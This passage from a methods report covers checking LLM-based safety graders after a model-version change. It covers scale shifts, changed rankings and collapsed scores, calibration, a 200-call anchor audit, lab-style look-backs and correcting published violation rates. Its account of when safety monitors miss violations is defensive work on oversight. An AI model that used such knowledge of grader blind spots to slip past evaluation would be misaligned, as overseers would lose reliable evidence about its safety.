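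Qwen's change was mainly a shift in scale, with the new version more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations on both the anchors and the pool, and on weak, middling and strong proposals. The remedy is calibration, which means fitting a rule that converts old scores into new ones. A rule fitted to 40 or more representative proposals typically removed about three-quarters of the average gap between old and new scores. It did little to reduce the gaps on individual proposals, much as Sunkavalli found when adjusting essay scores by their average error. Even a linear rule fitted to the whole pool removed less than 8% of the variation in the gaps.

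Gemma's change looks negligible on average, but the new version was stricter by 0.80 standard deviations on the weakest third of proposals and more lenient by 0.43 on the strongest third. No rule for converting old scores to new ones can recover the new ranking, because two proposals with the same old score can have different new scores. Evaluators can fix this by rescoring the old items with the new version or by keeping the old version. A changed ranking can still be an improvement. Of the six graders, the new Gemma agreed best with the human reviewers' soundness scores, with a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the others.

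The new version of Mistral gave 93% of the pool the same score. It still wrote a different justification for each proposal, and the number of defects it listed separated good anchors from flawed ones better than the old version's lists did. Only the final score had stopped working, so a tester who spot-checked the written reasoning would have found nothing wrong. Changing the temperature didn't help. Rewording the prompt restored part of the spread in scores, and the same model's scores didn't collapse at all on 48 code-review tasks. The remedy is to stop using the grader for that task, at least with that prompt.

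Differences in knowledge of the research topics seem to explain little of the gap between the old and new versions. When Zhang and Yang gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma identical facts about each proposal, the gap shrank by only 0.06 standard deviations. They could rule out an effect of 0.143 or more, but they do not claim equivalence because they calculated that bound from the data instead of choosing it beforehand.

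### An audit of about 200 calls

To identify the failure before a new version scores anything important, Zhang and Yang propose running both versions on a set of anchors that includes known good and known flawed items. This takes about 200 calls. The tester makes three checks in order:

| Check | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Has the score collapsed? | More than half the scores have one value, or good and flawed anchors differ by less than 0.30 standard deviations | Withhold the new version |
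| Has the order changed? | The two versions agree with each other less than either agrees with itself on a second run | Rescore, or keep the old version |
| Has the scale shifted? | The versions disagree on more than 10% of pass-or-fail decisions | Calibrate on the anchors |

After fixing the thresholds, Zhang and Yang tried the audit on two pairs of hosted models. On the anchors, GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations and disagreed with it on 12.5% of decisions, but still separated good from flawed proposals. The verdict was therefore to calibrate. On 220 further proposals, the shift was 0.73 standard deviations and the versions disagreed on 33% of decisions. Calibration reduced the disagreement to 19%. DeepSeek's larger V4 model was more lenient than the smaller one by 0.42 standard deviations, and the verdict was again to calibrate, but Zhang and Yang didn't test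 whether calibration worked on a larger pool for this pair.

These two tests used only the thresholds for a collapse and for disagreement, so the check for a changed order remains largely untested. It may also be too sensitive. On the anchors, the two GPT versions' rankings correlated at 0.85, while each version correlated with its own second run at about 0.9. Applied literally, the rule would have called for rescoring instead of calibration, and Qwen would have failed the same check.

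Zhang and Yang acknowledge that they settled the thresholds after seeing much of their data, and that three version changes are too few to estimate how often each failure occurs. Nobody has yet tried the audit on a replacement that the researchers didn't choose. The anchors overstated Gemma's shift and understated GPT's, so they can identify a type of failure but not measure its size. About 24 anchors were enough for graders that hadn't collapsed, as long as the set was chosen to include both good and flawed items. When the researchers drew eight anchors without ensuring that mix, 62% of the draws couldn't be used to check for a collapse.

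### The same failures in a yes-or-no grader

A safety grader that answers only "violating" or "acceptable" has no scoring scale to inspect, but examining the outputs on which two versions disagree can reveal similar failures. The table compares the original grader in the 10,000-output example with three possible replacements. The true violation rate is 2% in every case.

| Grader | Flags | Violations caught | False alarms | Flagged only by the old version | Flagged only by the new version |
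|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 278 | 180 | 98 | – | – |
| Shifted scale | 484 | 190 | 294 | 0 | 206 |
| Changed order | 278 | 160 | 118 | 73 | 73 |
| Lost resolution | 100 | 2 | 98 | 275 | 97 |

When the grader's scale has shifted, nearly all the disagreements are in the same direction. The team can calibrate by measuring the grader's new sensitivity and specificity and putting them into the correction formula.

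When the order has changed, each version flags some outputs that the other doesn't. The total in the table is still 278, so a chart of flagged rates would show no change, although the new version misses twice as many violations. A team can use the new error rates to correct an estimate of the total, but not to work out which outputs the new version would have flagged last year. A team that tracks individual violations or categories of harm therefore has to run the new version on the stored outputs.

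A grader that has lost its resolution flags violations and acceptable outputs at about the same rate. The grader in the table flags 1% of each, so its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 is zero. Correcting its 100 flags with the old error rates gives a violation rate of zero. No correction can recover the true violation rate from these flags, so the team has to withhold the result.

A safety team should check whether the grader's scores collapse toward a single value on an anchor set in which about half the outputs are violations. Zhang and Yang treat it as a warning sign when more than half the scores have the same value, but that test doesn't carry over here because the original grader correctly calls about 97% of outputs acceptable.

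### Handing over from one version to the next

The best time to compare two versions of a grader is while both are still running. The team needs the stored outputs, the prompts that produced them and the old grader's full answers. The team runs both versions on the same outputs, then runs each one twice on a few hundred of those outputs to see how many disagreements are random.

People then label every output on which the versions disagree, without knowing which version flagged it. They also label a random sample of the outputs on which the versions agree, because both versions may be wrong. With the stricter grader above, the versions disagree on 206 outputs, both flag 278 and both pass 9,516. Suppose people label 1,000 of the 9,516 and find no violations. At 95% confidence, there could still be up to about 28 violations that both versions missed. The new version catches 190 violations,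 so its sensitivity is at least 190/218, or 0.87. If that is too low for the safety claim, people have to label more of the outputs that both versions passed.

Next, the team reports a break in the trend. The stricter grader would raise the flagged rate from 2.8% to 4.8% with no change in the tested system, and a line joining the two points would look like a sharp decline in safety. The chart should end one series and start another, and show both versions' results at the break for the outputs they both graded. Sunkavalli similarly advises users of essay graders to put scores from different versions on a common scale before combining them.

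Some teams will want to keep using both graders, for instance because one costs less. The eCFR's *Analytic Systems* requires US laboratories that run the same test on different instruments to evaluate twice a year how the results relate. A test team could repeat the comparison of its graders on a similar schedule.

### When the old version has gone

If the provider has already withdrawn the old version, the team can use that version's stored verdicts instead. The team runs the new version on the same outputs and labels the disagreements as before. It can't rerun the old version to measure random variation, so it shouldn't attribute every disagreement to the update.

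If the team kept the outputs but not the verdicts, it can grade the old outputs with the new grader and rebuild the trend. It needs labelled samples from both the old and the current tested system, because the new grader's error rates may differ between them. If the team kept only the published rates, it has to start a new series and leave the old one as it is. Subtracting a typical difference between grader versions won't make the two series comparable, because some version changes raise the rates and others lower them.

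A replacement grader from another company needs extra care. Zhang and Yang's exploratory comparison of graders from different model families found 40% to 77% turnover in the top 30% of proposals. Teams whose graders run on GPT-4.1 can still avoid this problem by storing its verdicts before OpenAI shuts it down in January.

### Look-back after a failed check

In a laboratory, a failed control also casts doubt on results that doctors already have. *Analytic Systems* requires the laboratory to check whether the fault affected any patient results from the failed run or since the last acceptable run.

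Before that, the laboratory has to confirm that the fault is real. The review *Internal Quality Controls in the Medical Laboratory* advises staff to test a fresh vial of control material, since the old one may have evaporated or spoiled. Retesting the same vial isn't a good check, because the second result will often fall within the limits by chance. If the fresh vial fails too, staff stop reporting results, fix the cause and run the controls again. A test team can similarly start by having a second person check the disputed labels and by confirming that the parser read the grader's answers correctly, but it shouldn't keep rerunning the grader until one run passes.

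The laboratory then retests patient samples in batches of ten, working backwards from the failure. If any result in a batch needs correcting, staff retest the previous ten. They stop at the first batch that needs no corrections, which roughly marks when the fault began. If no usable samples remain, the review recommends issuing a corrected report stating that the result is invalid.

Westgard (2023), in *Questions on Patient re-testing after being out-of-control*, points out that "evaluate" doesn't necessarily mean "retest", and that few laboratories could repeat a whole day's work. Besides retesting everything or working backwards, laboratories can retest only abnormal results, results close to a decision limit, or results that differ sharply from the patient's earlier ones. They have to document and justify whichever policy they choose. *Recommendations for the application and follow-up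 of quality controls in medical laboratories* favours clear instructions for every type of test, so that staff don't have to improvise after a failure.

Westgard calls the batch of ten a rule of thumb. If a fault changes 20% of results, about 11% of batches of ten will contain no changed results, and in those cases the laboratory will stop too early. Batches of ten outputs would be too small for a safety grader, because at a violation rate of 2% most of them would contain no violations.

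A test team should work through reports instead of single outputs, starting with those whose rates are closest to a limit. If the limit is 1.5% and the failed check measured sensitivity at 0.60, a report that gave a corrected rate of 0.3% still supports its conclusion, but the team should correct the published rate. A report that gave 1.4% no longer supports the claim that the rate is below the limit, so the team should re-examine it straight away.

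The look-back normally starts at the last check the grader passed, but it can start later if the cause has a known date. If the fine-tune lowered the grader's sensitivity, reports on the system as it was before the fine-tune aren't affected. If the grader changed silently, the team can use dated anchor scores to narrow down when.

### Applying the look-back to the 218 flags

After the fine-tune, the team published a violation rate of 1.33%, based on 218 flags and a sensitivity of 0.90. In the revalidation that followed, the grader caught 120 of 200 violations from the current system, a sensitivity of 0.60. Human reviewers also checked the 218 flags and confirmed 120. Dividing those 120 confirmed flags by 0.60 gives an estimated 200 violations, or a rate of 2.0%. The 90% interval, which allows for chance in both the flags and the sensitivity, is about 1.7% to 2.4%.

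What happens to the safety case depends on its premise:

| Premise | Position of the interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1.5% | Entirely above the limit | Amend the premise or withdraw it |
| Fewer than 2.2% | On both sides of the limit | Suspend it until there is more evidence |
| Fewer than 2.5% | Entirely below the limit | Keep it, but correct the published rate |

The team can legitimately change the premise to "fewer than 2.5%" only if the rest of the safety case still holds with the higher figure. If the developer chose 1.5% because the system will have millions of users, a looser limit needs its own justification. The team also has to withdraw any statement that the fine-tune made the system safer, since the apparent improvement from 2.0% to 1.33% came entirely from the grader.

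The people who relied on the old figure need to know. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires a laboratory that finds an error in a reported result to promptly notify whoever ordered the test, issue a corrected report and keep copies of both versions. For a safety test, the people to notify would include those who approved the release and any outside body that received the safety case.

Anthropic used two methods to correct its web-browsing scores for Claude Sonnet 4.6. For the single-agent score, it marked the nine newly detected cases of leaked answers as wrong without rerunning the problems. For the multi-agent score, the better detector found 11 cases, so Anthropic removed the leaked answers and reran those problems, and the model still solved five. Marking every case as wrong is quicker but can make the score too low. Anthropic also disclosed that it had rechecked only the best-scoring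 single-agent setup, so readers know which results the review didn't cover.

### Using the grader in the meantime

A team may have to keep testing while it investigates, much as banks can sometimes use a model before validating it if they add controls. The simplest option is to go back to the previous grader version, if it is still available and its error rates still apply to the system being tested.

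Otherwise, people have to do more of the reading, and what they should read depends on the fault. If the grader has become too strict, reviewing every flag removes the extra false alarms. If it has started missing violations, people need to read outputs that it passed, because reviewing flags won't reveal what it missed. If it can no longer distinguish violations from acceptable outputs, its flags are no better than a random selection, and the team should ignore them.

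The team can also make a weaker claim that doesn't depend on the grader. If people label 1,000 randomly chosen outputs and find 20 violations, the team can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 2.9%. At two minutes per output, the labeling takes about 33 hours. The team could then report a rate of "fewer than 3%" while it works on the grader.

Interim use of the grader needs an end date and a named person who can extend it. Every result from this period should carry a note that the grader failed its check or that the check was inconclusive. Without this note, readers will assume that the usual error rates apply.

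### A record that an outsider can check

In September 2026, OpenAI published a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, changed it to 2% within hours, and restored 4.2% by the next evening. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reports that OpenAI described its changes to the launch figures as fixes to give the best estimate of the available model's performance. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the system card gave "barely any details" about the hallucination test, not even the number of items. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI said he would like companies to report what changed in the assessment when they revise a score.

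For a revalidated grader, an outside reviewer needs enough information to repeat the calculation and to see what the team decided before it knew the answer:

| Part of the record | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Configurations | The old and new grader, tested system, test set and labelling rule, with the dates of use |
| Plan | The safety claim, tolerance, sample size and pass mark, with proof that they predate the labels |
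| Sample | How the team chose the outputs, and the weight of each |
| Labels | Who labelled each output, what they could see, and how they settled disagreements |
| Results | All four counts for each category, as well as the error rates and their intervals |
| Decision | Who made it, and whether the claim was kept, suspended or amended |
| Look-back | Which earlier reports the team checked, which it didn't, and why |
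| Corrections | The original and corrected versions of each report, and who received them |

The record should include failed attempts. A reviewer who sees only the check that the grader passed can't tell whether it was the first attempt or the fifth. Zhang and Yang list every test they ran, including those that failed or found nothing, along with 17 changes to their plan. They also released all 14,882 grader calls, so other researchers can recalculate the results.

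Safety teams can't always publish their stored outputs, because these may contain working instructions for causing harm. They can publish the plan, counts and decisions, and let an outside reviewer read the outputs under controlled access. The reviewer should choose which outputs to relabel, including some that the grader passed, because the team's selection could leave out the grader's worst mistakes.
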